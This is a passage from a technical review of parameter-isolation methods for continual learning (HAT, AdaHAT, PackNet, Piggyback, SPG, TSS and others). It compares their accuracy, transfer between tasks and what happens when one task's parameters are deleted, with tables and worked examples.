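AdaHAT, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced, deals with a full network by allowing small changes to protected weights. Ordinary HAT blocks the gradient of a weight when earlier tasks use the units at both of its ends. AdaHAT counts how many earlier tasks use each of the two units and takes the smaller count, $n$, as the weight's importance. It then multiplies the gradient $g$ by a fraction:

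$$g' = \frac{r}{n+r}\; g, \qquad r = \frac{\alpha}{R + \varepsilon}$$

$R$, the quantity in HAT's penalty, is the share of still-unused units that the new task switches on. It tends to be large while the network has room and small when the network is nearly full. In the main experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.000001 and $\varepsilon$ was 0.1.

A weight that no earlier task uses has $n = 0$, so it gets its full gradient. If the new task switches on 40% of the unused units, $r$ is 0.000002, and a weight used by one earlier task gets about two millionths of its gradient. Once $R$ falls to zero, that weight gets about ten millionths, and a weight used by ten earlier tasks gets one millionth. So AdaHAT behaves much like HAT at first and loosens its protection later, starting with the weights used by the fewest tasks.

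Wang and colleagues tested it on 20 scrambled versions of MNIST, using a small network with hidden layers of 256, 100 and 64 units. The middle column gives the change in accuracy on old tasks after the network had learned them. The last column compares the network's accuracy on each new task, just after learning it, with that of a fresh network trained only on that task. Both are in percentage points.

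| Method | Average accuracy | Change on old tasks | New tasks compared with a fresh network |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 67.64% | −0.11 | −30.54 |
| AdaHAT | 79.90% | −14.68 | −2.49 |
| HAT with its gradient protection removed | 48.83% | −49.68 | −3.14 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 52.25% | −42.04 | −8.86 |

HAT preserved its performance on old tasks but could barely learn new ones, while AdaHAT lost nearly 15 points on old tasks but gained 28 on new ones. On the sequence of 50 tasks, HAT was slightly ahead until it ran out of capacity, and AdaHAT led from then on. Removing either the count of earlier tasks or the measure of remaining capacity from AdaHAT's rule lowered accuracy, though each reduced version still beat HAT on the long sequence.

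Wang and colleagues designed the experiment to use up the network's capacity. They set HAT's penalty on new units to 0.1, well below the usual 0.75, so HAT ran out of free units sooner than normal. A second test, on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, is harder to interpret. AdaHAT had a better forgetting ratio than HAT (−0.62 against −0.75), but HAT lost 45.59 points on old tasks, which its design should prevent. One possible cause is the network's normalisation layers, which HAT's masks don't protect if all tasks share them.

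AdaHAT's results also depend heavily on $\alpha$. At ten times the chosen value, the network forgot much more, and at a tenth of it, accuracy began to fall after about 15 tasks. A few millionths of a gradient can do this much damage possibly because Wang and colleagues trained with Adam, which adjusts each weight's step to the recent size of its gradients. Shrinking a gradient a millionfold may therefore shrink the step by far less.

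AdaHAT gains room to learn by giving up HAT's exact guarantee that an old task's outputs stay fixed. Those outputs can now drift with every new task, by an amount nobody can predict. It also becomes less clear which parameters hold which task's knowledge. When a later task has adjusted an earlier task's weights, switching off the later task's own units leaves those adjustments in place. HAT's rigidity hinders continual learning, but it prevents later training from changing the weights reserved for earlier tasks.

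### How much accuracy depends on the task label

All the results so far assume that someone tells the network which task each input belongs to. *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* splits the problem of working without this label into two parts. For an input $x$, the probability of class $j$ in task $k$ is

$$P(j, k \mid x) = P(j \mid x, k)\; P(k \mid x)$$

The first factor is choosing among one task's classes, a problem that isolation methods already solve. The second is recognising the task. If a network gives the right class a probability of 0.9 within its task, but gives the right task a probability of 0.5, the right class gets an overall probability of 0.45. The paper proves that good performance without labels requires both factors to be good. It also proves that recognising the task is equivalent, up to a bound, to out-of-distribution detection, in which each task's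 model has to identify inputs that are not from its task.

HAT is not trained to work without task labels. The simplest way to use it without one is to run the image through the network with each task's mask in turn and take the largest output from any head. But a head trained only on cats and dogs may give a high output for "dog" when the image shows a lorry.

The researchers therefore combined HAT with CSI, an existing method for detecting unfamiliar images. CSI trains each task's model to treat rotated copies of its own images as unfamiliar, so it needs no data from other tasks. The table gives accuracy with and without the task label.

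| Tasks | HAT, label given | HAT, no label | HAT with CSI, label given | HAT with CSI, no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 tasks | 99.9% | 81.9% | 99.9% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 96.7% | 62.7% | 98.7% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 84.0% | 41.1% | 92.0% | 63.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 85.0% | 25.6% | 94.3% | 54.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10 tasks | 63.8% | 29.8% | 72.4% | 47.1% |

Without the task label, HAT lost 43 points when CIFAR-100 was split into ten tasks and 59 points when it was split into twenty. Some loss is unavoidable, because choosing among 100 classes is harder than choosing among ten or five. The best replay method in the comparison lost 30 and 40 points on the same splits. Replay has an advantage because the network sees old and new classes together during training.

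Adding CSI reduced the accuracy HAT lost without task labels to 29 points on the ten CIFAR-100 tasks and 40 points on the twenty tasks. CSI also made each task's classifier more accurate, so the accuracies alone don't show how much better the network became at recognising tasks. Dividing accuracy without the label by accuracy with it gives a rough estimate of how often the network chose the right task for images it could classify correctly within their task. With CSI, this share rose from about 49% to about 69% on the ten tasks, and from about 30% to about 58% on the twenty.

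The supermasks of Wortsman and colleagues also lost much of their accuracy without task labels. On the ten CIFAR-100 tasks, they scored 87.9% with the label and 44.6% when choosing the largest output without it. On CIFAR-10, this simple rule scored about 62%, while the researchers' entropy test, which had worked very well on scrambled digits, scored 50.2%.

### Learning to reject other tasks' inputs

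A task's head learns to reject inputs from other tasks more easily when it trains on real examples of them. In *A Multi-Head Model for Continual Learning via Out-of-Distribution Replay*, Kim, Ke and Liu (2022) stored a few images from every task. They gave each new head an extra output meaning "none of these" and trained it to choose that output for the stored images from earlier tasks.

The method started from a vision transformer, a type of image network, trained on 611 ImageNet classes that didn't overlap with the test data. It kept the transformer frozen and trained small added layers, called adapters, for each task. HAT's masks protected the adapter weights that earlier tasks had used. At test time, the method compared the outputs of all the heads, giving more weight to a head if the image resembled the images that head was trained on.

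Early heads were at a disadvantage because they were trained to reject images from other tasks when few such tasks existed. On the twenty CIFAR-100 tasks, 73% of the misclassified images went to a task earlier than the right one. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained the old heads with images from newer tasks. Misclassified images then went about equally often to earlier and later tasks, and accuracy rose from 66.19% to 70.53%.

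The method averaged 71.59% over five sets of tasks. HAT, using the same pretrained network and a simpler rule for guessing the task, averaged 62.68%, and the best other method averaged 68.25%. Halving the number of stored images lowered the method's average slightly, to 71.44%, but using a backbone pretrained on only 200 ImageNet classes lowered it to 57.80%.

HAT's masks still protect the shared adapter weights, but this way of recognising tasks makes the heads less separate. Each head is trained to reject other tasks' images, so those tasks' data shapes it. Because the old heads are retrained, later tasks influence earlier heads as well as the reverse. The method also has to keep old images, which parameter isolation otherwise avoids. CSI has neither drawback, but it was much less accurate without the task label than with it.

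### Isolated modules in language models

Isolation requires few new parameters per task when it starts from a pretrained language model, because a small module can adapt the large frozen model to each task. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Rehearsal-free Continual Language Learning via Efficient Parameter Isolation*, gave every task a small private set of parameters alongside a shared model. Their method, EPI, keeps no data from earlier tasks. At test time, it selects which private parameters to load using a rule that has no trained parameters.

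Zeng, Li and Ayesh (2025), in *Neural Networks Remember More*, compared EPI with other methods on five text classification datasets: news articles, business reviews, product reviews, questions and answers, and encyclopedia entries. With reduced training data, EPI averaged 72.7%, while joint training on all five datasets reached 75.6%. EPI both isolated parameters and inferred the task label, yet it finished only about three points behind joint training, a much smaller loss than HAT suffered on images from missing labels alone. The datasets probably explain much of the difference, because an encyclopedia entry looks very unlike a product review, whereas the CIFAR-100 tasks are groups of classes from a single collection. The two review datasets are alike, but both are labelled for sentiment, so confusing one with the other may do little harm.

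Zeng and colleagues avoided choosing a module by adding all of them together. They trained a separate module for each task on top of RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model. For each task $i$, they recorded the change that training had made to the module's weights, and then added up the changes:

$$\tau = \sum_i \lambda\, \tau_i$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the change for task $i$, and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor set to 0.25. The combined module handles every task, so it needs no task label. With the full training data, it averaged 77.2% using adapters and 75.8% using LoRA, another kind of small module. EPI scored 76.3%. Each score is an average of two runs, so a gap of about one point is weak evidence that adding modules works better than selecting one.

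Summing the modules worked only when they were related. The good results came from starting each module with the trained weights of the one before it. Starting from the average of all earlier modules worked nearly as well, scoring 76.2% with adapters and 74.6% with LoRA. When each module started from scratch, the sum scored 30.0% with adapters and 22.0% with LoRA.

Zeng and colleagues' modules are thus isolated only in that training one leaves the saved copies of the others unchanged. Each module starts from what the model learned on earlier tasks, and the model uses the sum of all the modules for every answer. Someone could remove one task's module from the sum, but the later modules would still carry some of that task's influence.

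## What does isolation cost in transfer between tasks?

Zuffer and colleagues count reusing past knowledge and not forgetting it among the basic requirements of continual reinforcement learning. Isolation methods meet these two requirements to very different degrees.

### Measuring transfer

Write $A_{t,k}$ for the accuracy on task $t$ once the network has learned task $k$, and $B_t$ for the accuracy of a separate network trained only on task $t$. For a sequence of $T$ tasks, Konishi and colleagues calculate

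$$\text{forward} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(A_{t,t} - B_t), \qquad \text{backward} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(A_{t,T} - A_{t,t})$$

Suppose that a network learns three tasks, with these accuracies:

| Task | Separate network | Just after learning it | After all three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 76% |
| 2 | 70% | 73% | 75% |
| 3 | 60% | 66% | 66% |

Forward transfer is $(0 + 3 + 6)/3 = 3$ percentage points. Backward transfer is $(-4 + 2)/2 = -1$ point, because task 1 lost four points and task 2 gained two.

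If the network freezes everything a task uses and applies the same mask each time, $A_{t,T}$ equals $A_{t,t}$, and every term in the backward sum is zero. Freezing would have prevented both the loss on task 1 and the gain on task 2. Forward transfer is then the method's average accuracy minus that of separate networks, which makes isolation methods easy to score.

### What a new task may use

Isolation methods differ in how much earlier learning they make available to a new task and in whether the task has to use it.

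| Method | Learned weights a new task can use | Can it leave some out? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | None | n/a |
| Supermasks on random weights | None | n/a |
| Piggyback | The pretrained backbone | Yes |
| PackNet | The weights of all earlier tasks | No |
| Hard attention to the task (HAT) | Those between units whose gates it opens | Yes |
| Winning subnetworks | Any it selects from earlier tasks | Yes |

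Piggyback thus rules out transfer between the added tasks, while PackNet makes reuse compulsory.

Kang, Mina and colleagues (2022) proposed a middle course in *Forget-free Continual Learning with Winning Subnetworks*. As with supermasks, every weight has a score, and each task uses only the top-scoring $c$% of the weights in each layer. But training also adjusts the values of weights that no earlier task selected. Weights that an earlier task selected are frozen, and a new task can reuse them at their old values or skip them.

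In a layer of ten weights with $c = 30$, task 1 might select weights 1, 2 and 3, and task 2 might select weights 2, 5 and 6. Task 2 reuses weight 2 unchanged and trains weights 5 and 6. Five weights are frozen after both tasks, one fewer than if the tasks had shared no weights.

Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2023) compared the method with PackNet and supermasks in *Forget-free Continual Learning with Soft-Winning SubNetworks*. The table gives average accuracy.

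| Tasks | PackNet | Supermasks | Winning subnetworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 scrambled versions | 96.37% | 96.31% | 96.41% |
| 5 different image datasets | 92.81% | 93.28% | 93.41% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 58.78% | 61.70% | 61.79% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 40 tasks | 55.46% | 59.60% | 71.96% |
| Rotated handwritten characters, 100 tasks | 30.70% | 58.14% | 87.28% |

The figures for winning subnetworks are the best of six settings of $c$, so their tiny leads over supermasks in the first three rows are not meaningful, unlike the differences on the two long sequences. Separate networks reached 82.13% on the handwritten characters, so forward transfer was about five points for winning subnetworks and minus 51 for PackNet. Circles, curves and straight lines recur in all the characters, so there was plenty to reuse. The small network probably explains part of PackNet's score on Tiny ImageNet,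 since De Lange and colleagues got 67.52% with PackNet on their own 40-task split.

Kang and colleagues also report a "forward transfer" score, but they calculate it differently, from the network's accuracy on a task before it has trained on that task. The task's output layer is still untrained at that point, so the score is a poor measure of whether the features feeding into that layer are useful. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, the score was within 0.2 points of zero for PackNet, supermasks and winning subnetworks.

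### Too little room, or poor reuse?

Mallya and Lazebnik's experiments could not show whether PackNet's late tasks are hurt more by a lack of free weights or by frozen weights that don't suit them. Compacting, Picking and Growing (CPG) comes closer to separating these effects because researchers can switch off its parts separately.

Hung, Tu and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Compacting, Picking and Growing for Unforgetting Continual Learning*. For each new task, CPG does the following:

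1. Set an accuracy goal, for example the accuracy that a separately fine-tuned network reaches.
2. Learn a Piggyback-style mask that picks useful weights from earlier tasks, and train the free weights at the same time.
3. If accuracy falls short of the goal, add units or filters to the network and train again.
4. Prune the new weights little by little for as long as accuracy meets the goal, then freeze those that remain.

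Without the picking mask, every task uses all earlier weights, and the method becomes an older one called Pack and Expand. If the network may not grow either, what remains is PackNet. Hung and colleagues ran all three on CIFAR-100, split into 20 tasks of five classes. They list accuracy task by task, so one can average the first five and the last five separately:

| Method | First 5 tasks | Last 5 tasks | All 20 | Network size |
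|---|---|---|---|---|
| PackNet | 76.2% | 63.1% | 67.5% | 1× |
| Pack and Expand | 76.6% | 75.5% | 77.1% | 2× |
| CPG | 77.9% | 80.3% | 80.9% | 1.5× |
| Separate networks | 77.1% | 76.8% | 78.8% | 20× |

The last five tasks were about as hard as the first five, judging by the separate networks, but PackNet scored almost 14 points below those networks on them. Letting the network grow recovered 12 of those points, so most of the shortfall came from a lack of room. Picking which old weights to reuse added nearly five more points with a smaller network and took CPG past the separate networks, so having to reuse all the old weights also did some harm, though less. These results come from one sequence of tasks on one type of network, and the split between the two causes could be quite different when the tasks have less in common.

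Piggyback is a useful contrast because its tasks never compete for weights. If one does badly, the backbone probably lacks suitable features. Hung and colleagues repeated Piggyback's five added tasks on ResNet-50, and CPG was more accurate on all of them. The gap was widest on paintings, where CPG reached 77.15% and Piggyback 71.33%. Normalisation probably explains part of this gap, because CPG stores normalisation values for every task, and Mallya and colleagues had raised Piggyback to about 74% on paintings just by training new ones. The remaining three points or so presumably come from weights that CPG could train for paintings or reuse from the other added tasks.

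### Letting every weight move a little

Konishi and colleagues gave up strict freezing to get more transfer. Their method, SPG, lets each task use the whole network and slows down changes to weights that matter to earlier tasks. After a task, it calculates the gradient $g$ of every weight once more and turns it into an importance between 0 and 1:

$$q = \left|\tanh\left(\frac{g - \mu}{s}\right)\right|$$

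Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the gradients in that layer. SPG keeps each weight's highest importance, $q$, across the tasks so far. During the next task, it multiplies the weight's gradient by $1 - q$, so a weight with an importance of 0.9 gets a tenth of its usual gradient.

A weight's importance to an old task can change as other weights change. SPG therefore recalculates that importance through the old tasks' output layers, using the new task's images in place of the old ones. Without this step, accuracy on 20 CIFAR-100 tasks fell from 75.9% to 70.4%.

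Konishi and colleagues tested SPG on separate sequences of dissimilar and similar tasks. In the dissimilar sequences, each task had different classes from CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet or ImageNet. In the similar ones, the model answered the same question about a different person in each task, either whether a celebrity was smiling or which character a writer had written. The table shows transfer in percentage points, averaged separately over five dissimilar sequences and four similar ones.

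| Method | Dissimilar: accuracy | Forward | Backward | Similar: accuracy | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 58.1% | n/a | n/a | 78.5% | n/a | n/a |
| Ordinary training | 42.8% | −3.6 | −12.3 | 85.3% | +6.0 | +0.8 |
| Supermasks | 57.7% | −0.4 | 0.0 | 78.3% | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| HAT | 55.4% | −2.7 | 0.0 | 82.3% | +3.8 | 0.0 |
| Winning subnetworks | 60.7% | +2.7 | 0.0 | 84.9% | +6.4 | 0.0 |
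| SPG | 61.8% | +7.5 | −4.0 | 87.4% | +7.3 | +1.8 |

SPG beat HAT by about six points on dissimilar tasks and five on similar ones. On dissimilar tasks, it forgot a little but gained more from forward transfer. Its lead over winning subnetworks on these tasks comes mainly from a sequence of 100 ImageNet tasks (58.1% against 51.9%), but winning subnetworks did better on both CIFAR-100 sequences.

On the similar tasks, ordinary training with no protection against forgetting beat every isolation method in the table. When each task is a variation on the last, there is little to forget, and freezing parameters mostly hinders learning.

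Konishi and colleagues blame HAT's weak transfer on capacity. They point out that the forward transfer of isolation methods tends to decline over a dissimilar sequence, and they measured how many weights HAT had completely blocked by the end. Setting those measurements beside HAT's transfer scores gives a more mixed picture:

| Tasks | Weights blocked at the end | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|
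| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 41.8% | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 99.6% | −4.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 20 tasks | 38.6% | −2.8 |
| Faces, 10 celebrities | 9.8% | +4.4 |
| Handwriting, 20 writers | 97.5% | +4.9 |

HAT transferred well on handwriting when its network was almost full, but badly on Tiny ImageNet when well over half of the network was free. Task similarity seems to have mattered more than the number of free weights. Particular layers could still have run short even with free weights elsewhere, since De Lange and colleagues found that HAT's early layers fill up first.

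Like AdaHAT, SPG no longer keeps each task's knowledge in separate weights. Konishi and colleagues tried a stricter version that fully blocked updates to every weight above a chosen importance threshold. Accuracy fell to 57.7% on dissimilar tasks and 86.3% on similar ones, which is still above HAT.

### Passing on scores instead of weights

*Sub-network Discovery and Soft-masking for Continual Learning of Mixed Tasks* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces TSS, a method that achieves forward transfer without any forgetting. TSS adds small adapter layers with random weights to BART, a pretrained language model, and never changes the weights of either. As with supermasks, training on each task produces scores for the adapter weights, and a threshold turns the scores into a mask.

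The scores for a new task start from their values at the end of the previous task. This alone would mostly transfer what was useful for that task, so TSS also applies SPG's idea to the scores, measuring how important each one was to earlier tasks and shrinking its gradient accordingly. The scores then accumulate knowledge from the whole sequence, while each task's finished mask is stored unchanged.

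Ke and colleagues mixed 40 language tasks in random order and averaged results over five such orders. The tasks they class as similar are 19 on sentiment in reviews of different products and five on finding names in text. The other 16, which they class as dissimilar, involve summarising conversations, classifying texts and writing dialogue responses. Each column below uses its own measure, so results can be compared only within a column.

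| Method | Sentiment | Names | Summaries | Text classes | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately fine-tuned models | 85.55 | 59.33 | 39.07 | 91.07 | 24.14 |
| HAT | 87.45 | 50.16 | 35.21 | 89.85 | 20.98 |
| Supermasks | 85.83 | 58.93 | 38.23 | 90.66 | 24.71 |
| TSS without shrinking gradients | 88.89 | 34.79 | 36.11 | 89.99 | 24.19 |
| TSS | 90.61 | 62.13 | 38.29 | 90.70 | 24.56 |

TSS beat HAT on all five kinds of task. It scored three to five points higher than supermasks on the similar tasks but barely higher on the dissimilar ones, which had little to share. HAT even lost about one point on average to forgetting, because tasks that generate text share the language model's output layer, which HAT can't divide among tasks.

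The fourth row is the best evidence in this section that reuse alone can badly hurt a task. Starting each task from the previous task's scores, with no further precaution, cut the result on finding names from 58.93 to 34.79. Lack of capacity can't explain the drop, because no task uses up any of the random weights. The previous task's scores were a bad starting point when they came from a different kind of task, such as summarising. When all the tasks in the sequence involved finding names, the result with the same method was 62.42.

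TSS still has no backward transfer, which Ke and colleagues leave to future work. Earlier tasks also have some influence on each mask, as they do when a supermask starts from an average of earlier ones.

### Transfer in reinforcement learning

Image classification may be a poor test of transfer, because learning one task often helps little with another. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) built *Continual World* to test transfer between related tasks. A simulated robot arm learns ten skills in a row, such as hammering, closing a window and pushing an object, and then repeats the sequence, practicing each skill for a million steps each time.

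Their measure of forward transfer also rewards faster learning. If $S$ is the average success rate while the network trains on a task, and $R$ is the same average for a network learning from scratch, then

$$\text{forward transfer} = \frac{S - R}{1 - R}$$

Raising the average from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore scores 0.2. The results for all 20 rounds were:

| Method | Final success rate | Drop on old tasks | Forward transfer |
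|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

Wołczyk and colleagues tested seven continual learning methods. PackNet had the highest success rate and was the only one that combined good retention with positive transfer, so they consider isolation a promising direction. They also note a practical drawback, which is that PackNet gave each task 5% of the weights and so required knowing the number of tasks in advance.

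A transfer score of 0.19 is still low. To estimate how much transfer was possible, Wołczyk and colleagues trained a network on each of the ten tasks and then fine-tuned it on each of the ten. If every task in the sequence could benefit as much as it did from the earlier task that helped it most, the average score would be 0.46. How much a task gained depended more on the task itself than on which task the network had learned first. Unplugging a peg, for example, benefited from almost any earlier training, which suggests that much of what transfers is fairly general.

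PackNet's transfer fell from 0.21 in the first round to 0.17 in the second, even though its frozen weights already contained a working solution to every task. It had fewer free weights by the second round, but it shouldn't have needed any for a task it had already solved. Poor reuse of the frozen weights is the more natural explanation.

Some of the low transfer comes from the training procedure, though. Even a network trained twice in a row on the same skill had an average score of only 0.38. The standard procedure discards the recorded experience at each change of task and starts with random actions. Keeping the old experience raised the score to 0.58, in a version with a single output layer for both rounds.

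Shorter sequences give more direct evidence that forced reuse can reduce transfer. Wołczyk and colleagues chose sets of three tasks, A, B and C, in which A was good preparation for C and B was not. Learning B in between reduced A's benefit to C, even in PackNet, where A's weights were intact. They suspect that having B's weights active was enough to reduce the benefit.

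## What breaks, and what remains, when one task's parameters are deleted?

If task B uses features that the network learned for task A, deleting A's parameters may ruin B. The founding papers on parameter isolation don't include tests of this, because the methods were designed to keep every task, but their equations show which tasks would be at risk.

Deleting a task here means erasing the parameters that the network learned from the task's data, along with the task's mask and output layer. Erasing a parameter means setting it to zero or to a new random value.

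### Which tasks can go without harming others?

In a progressive network, each column takes input from all earlier ones, so only the last column can go without affecting another task.

The damage to a later column depends on how much it used the deleted one. The noise test with which Rusu and colleagues checked their Fisher scores comes close to measuring this. If $v_k$ is the variance of the noise in one layer of column $k$ that halves the game score, the column's share of the responsibility for that layer is

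$$\frac{1/v_k}{\sum_j 1/v_j}$$

Suppose noise with a variance of 0.5 in the old column halves the score, while the new column can take a variance of 2 before the same drop. Sensitivity is the inverse of the variance, which is 2 for the old column and 0.5 for the new one, so the old column accounts for 80% of the total. Deletion is more drastic than noise because it removes the features altogether. The Atari networks with the worst transfer relied entirely on the old columns for vision, so without those columns their policies would have almost no information for choosing actions.

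In PackNet, each task's mask includes the weights of every earlier task, so deleting a task removes weights that all later tasks use. PackNet sets pruned weights to zero, so erasing the last task's weights restores exactly the network that existed before training on it. Deleting the first task, ImageNet, is the worst case because it also requires deleting the shared biases, which would otherwise keep some of ImageNet's influence.

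In Piggyback, each task depends only on the shared backbone and its own mask, so deleting one task's mask doesn't affect the other tasks. Deleting the backbone breaks every task, because the masks only select which of its weights to use.

In hard attention to the task (HAT), whether deleting one task's parameters harms another task depends on which units they share. Suppose that task 1 uses units $x_1$ and $y_1$, and task 2 uses $x_1$, $x_2$ and $y_2$. Task 2 keeps $y_1$ switched off, so erasing the weight $x_1 \to y_1$ doesn't affect task 2. But $x_1$ gets its value from weights in the layer below, which the network trained for task 1, and erasing those too would break task 2. One can keep the shared weights, as Duan's library does, but then part of what the network learned from task 1 remains. HAT's masks show which units the tasks share, so one can list the tasks that a deletion would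 affect before carrying it out.

| Method | Tasks that can go without harming others | What other deletions break |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | Any | n/a |
| Progressive networks | The last | Every later task |
| PackNet | The last | Every later task |
| Piggyback | Any added task | Deleting the backbone breaks every task |
| Supermasks on random weights | Any | n/a |
| HAT | The last, and any whose units no later task uses | Later tasks that share its units |
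| Winning subnetworks | The last, and any whose weights no later task selects | Later tasks that share its weights |

A task can also leave traces in parameters outside its final mask. HAT opens every gate about halfway at the start of each epoch, so training on a task adjusts every unfrozen weight, including many that the task doesn't end up using. The next task then starts from those adjusted values. Özdenizci, Rueckert and Legenstein (2025), in *Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning*, prevent this kind of leak by giving all unused weights new random values after each task. Their method builds on winning subnetworks, where a weight can likewise be trained and then left out of the final mask.

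### An example with two weights

Suppose that task A requires the output $2x$. The network learns the weight $a = 2$ and freezes it. Task B requires the output $3x$ and may use A's weight, so it only has to learn an extra weight $b$:

$$(a + b)\,x = (2 + b)\,x = 3x, \qquad b = 1$$

For an input of 4, B correctly gives 12. If we delete A by setting $a$ to zero, B gives 4. B's own weight is intact, but it holds only the difference between the two tasks.

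The deletion also fails to remove A completely. Anyone who knows that B should output $3x$ and sees that $b = 1$ can work out that A's weight was $3 - 1 = 2$. Exact unlearning would leave $b = 3$, the value that B would have learned without A.

Now suppose that B cannot use A's weight. It has to satisfy $bx = 3x$, so it learns $b = 3$. Deleting A then changes nothing for B, and B's weight contains no information about A. But B has to learn the whole task from its own data.

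In a large network, recovering A's weights from B's would be far harder, because many different settings of A's weights could have led to the same weights for B. But B's weights would have been different if the network had never learned A, so deleting A's parameters doesn't remove all of A's influence.

### How much would a PackNet task lose?

PackNet's weight budget for VGG-16 shows how many weights a deletion would take from other tasks. If the tasks arrive in the order ImageNet, birds, cars and flowers, the car task uses about 96.3 million weights, of which 16.75 million come from birds. Deleting birds therefore removes about 17% of the weights that cars use. The same calculation for every pair of tasks gives:

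| Deleted task | Loss for birds | Loss for cars | Loss for flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80% | 70% | 63% |
| Birds | n/a | 17% | 16% |
| Cars | 0% | n/a | 12% |
| Flowers | 0% | 0% | n/a |

If PackNet leaves the final task unpruned, flowers use all 134 million weights and lose 12.5% of them when birds are deleted.

These percentages are a poor guide to how much accuracy a task would lose. Mallya and Lazebnik found that a newly added task lost little accuracy when they zeroed the smallest half or three quarters of its weights, even before retraining. Deletion would probably do more harm per weight, because it would remove the weights that PackNet had kept for their large size, and later tasks had trained with those weights in place.

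Özdenizci and colleagues did delete tasks, but from their own method, which selects the old weights each task reuses. They split CIFAR-10 into five tasks and CIFAR-100 into ten, then deleted three tasks at random during each run by giving their weights new random values. Without repair, the remaining tasks lost an average of 1.07 percentage points of accuracy per deletion on CIFAR-10 and 1.44 on CIFAR-100. The worst-hit tasks lost 3.41 and 5.31 points.

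The averages understate the harm to dependent tasks because they include tasks learned before the deleted one, which can't lose anything, and deletions of the most recent task, which harm no other task. Even so, the losses are modest. The later tasks had reused only part of what was deleted, equal to about a fifth of one task's weights. That is close to the 17% that the cars task would lose in PackNet, but the comparison is loose because PackNet's later tasks have to use every old weight. They also start from a network trained on ImageNet, while Özdenizci and colleagues' networks did not.

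### What remains after the deletion?

In PackNet, a task's mask records which weights belong to it, so discarding the mask without deleting those weights leaves the network able to do much of the task. Özdenizci and colleagues also tested PackNet this way, discarding only the task's mask at each deletion request. The network still classified 58.19% of images from the deleted CIFAR-100 tasks correctly, compared with 75.01% for the tasks it was meant to keep and 10% for guessing.

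Erasing the output layer makes the deletion look more thorough than it is. Without an output layer for cars, the network can't name any car, even if all the features it uses to recognise cars are still there. According to *Unmerge* (2026), Hatami and colleagues have argued that the output layer is often responsible when a network appears to have unlearned a class. Low accuracy on a deleted task is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge has gone. A better check is to train a new output layer on the remaining features and measure its accuracy on the task.

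Mallya and Lazebnik ran almost this experiment as a baseline for PackNet. They kept the ImageNet-trained VGG-16 unchanged and trained only a new output layer for each of the other tasks. The table gives percentage errors.

| Task | Guessing | New output layer only | Separate network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 99.5 | 36.76 | 22.57 |
| Cars | 99.5 | 56.42 | 13.97 |
| Flowers | 99.0 | 20.50 | 8.65 |

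The new output layer classified 79.5% of flower images correctly, which is 87% of a separate network's accuracy. On cars it got 43.6%, about half of a separate network's accuracy. So if someone deleted the flower task's parameters and kept the ImageNet features, a new output layer could restore most of the lost ability, while deleting the car task's parameters would remove much more.

These figures are a lower bound on what remains, because someone could also retrain the rest of the network. The results also depend on the training procedure. On ResNet-50, a new output layer for cars had an error of 58.15% in the PackNet paper but 47.20% in the Piggyback paper, where Mallya and colleagues trained it for longer and with a different algorithm. A weak attempt to restore a deleted ability may therefore make it look harder to restore than it is.

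The ImageNet network in this baseline had never trained on the flower or car datasets. Deletion that left a network exactly as if it had never trained on the task would therefore leave the same shared features. Erasing a task's own parameters can't make the task harder to learn than it was before the network trained on it. Making it harder would mean damaging the shared features, which the other tasks need.

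Another of Mallya and Lazebnik's experiments suggests that relearning a task properly may take few parameters. When they pruned 90% of the weights trained on a new task, the task kept only about 5% of the network's weights, but retraining brought its error nearly back to the level before pruning:

| Task | Error before pruning | Error with about 5% of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 24.13% | 24.72% |
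| Cars | 15.75% | 17.84% |
| Flowers | 8.96% | 9.48% |

Mallya and Lazebnik take this as a sign of effective transfer, since a few changes to the ImageNet network are enough for good accuracy. The same result is discouraging for deletion, because if the shared features lack only a small part of what a task needs, someone might be able to replace that part with little effort.

But the experiment shows only that a small set of weights can be enough. To find that set, the method first trained all 67 million free weights. Five percent of VGG-16 is still about 6.7 million weights. The training also used every available image of birds, cars or flowers, and someone trying to restore a deleted task might have far fewer.

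Neither the new output layers nor the 90% pruning tested deletion. A test would delete one task's parameters, retrain the network on a limited number of that task's examples, and compare it with a network that had never learned the task. If the first network relearned the task faster than the second learned it, some of what it had learned must have survived the deletion.

### Three remedies and their costs

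One remedy is to learn the removable task last, so that no other task depends on it. This works with every method in the deletion table and needs no change to the training. But someone has to know in advance which task they might want to delete. In PackNet, the last task also has the fewest free weights, so the network may learn it less well.

The removable task must also stay the last one learned. When a new task arrives, one has to delete the removable task, train the network on the new one, and then train it on the removable task again. That requires keeping the removable task's data, which would be a problem if the task is to be deleted because somebody wants their data erased. If there are several removable tasks, one can delete them safely only by starting with the most recently learned and working backward.

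Another remedy is to prevent other tasks from using the removable task's weights. In a progressive network, this means leaving out the lateral connections from that task's column. In PackNet, it means excluding that task's weights from every later mask. If the bird weights are excluded from the car task's mask, the car task loses access to 16.75 million of the 83.75 million frozen weights but can still train the same 50.25 million free ones. It loses only the benefit the bird weights might have provided, and may even do better without them if they would have interfered.

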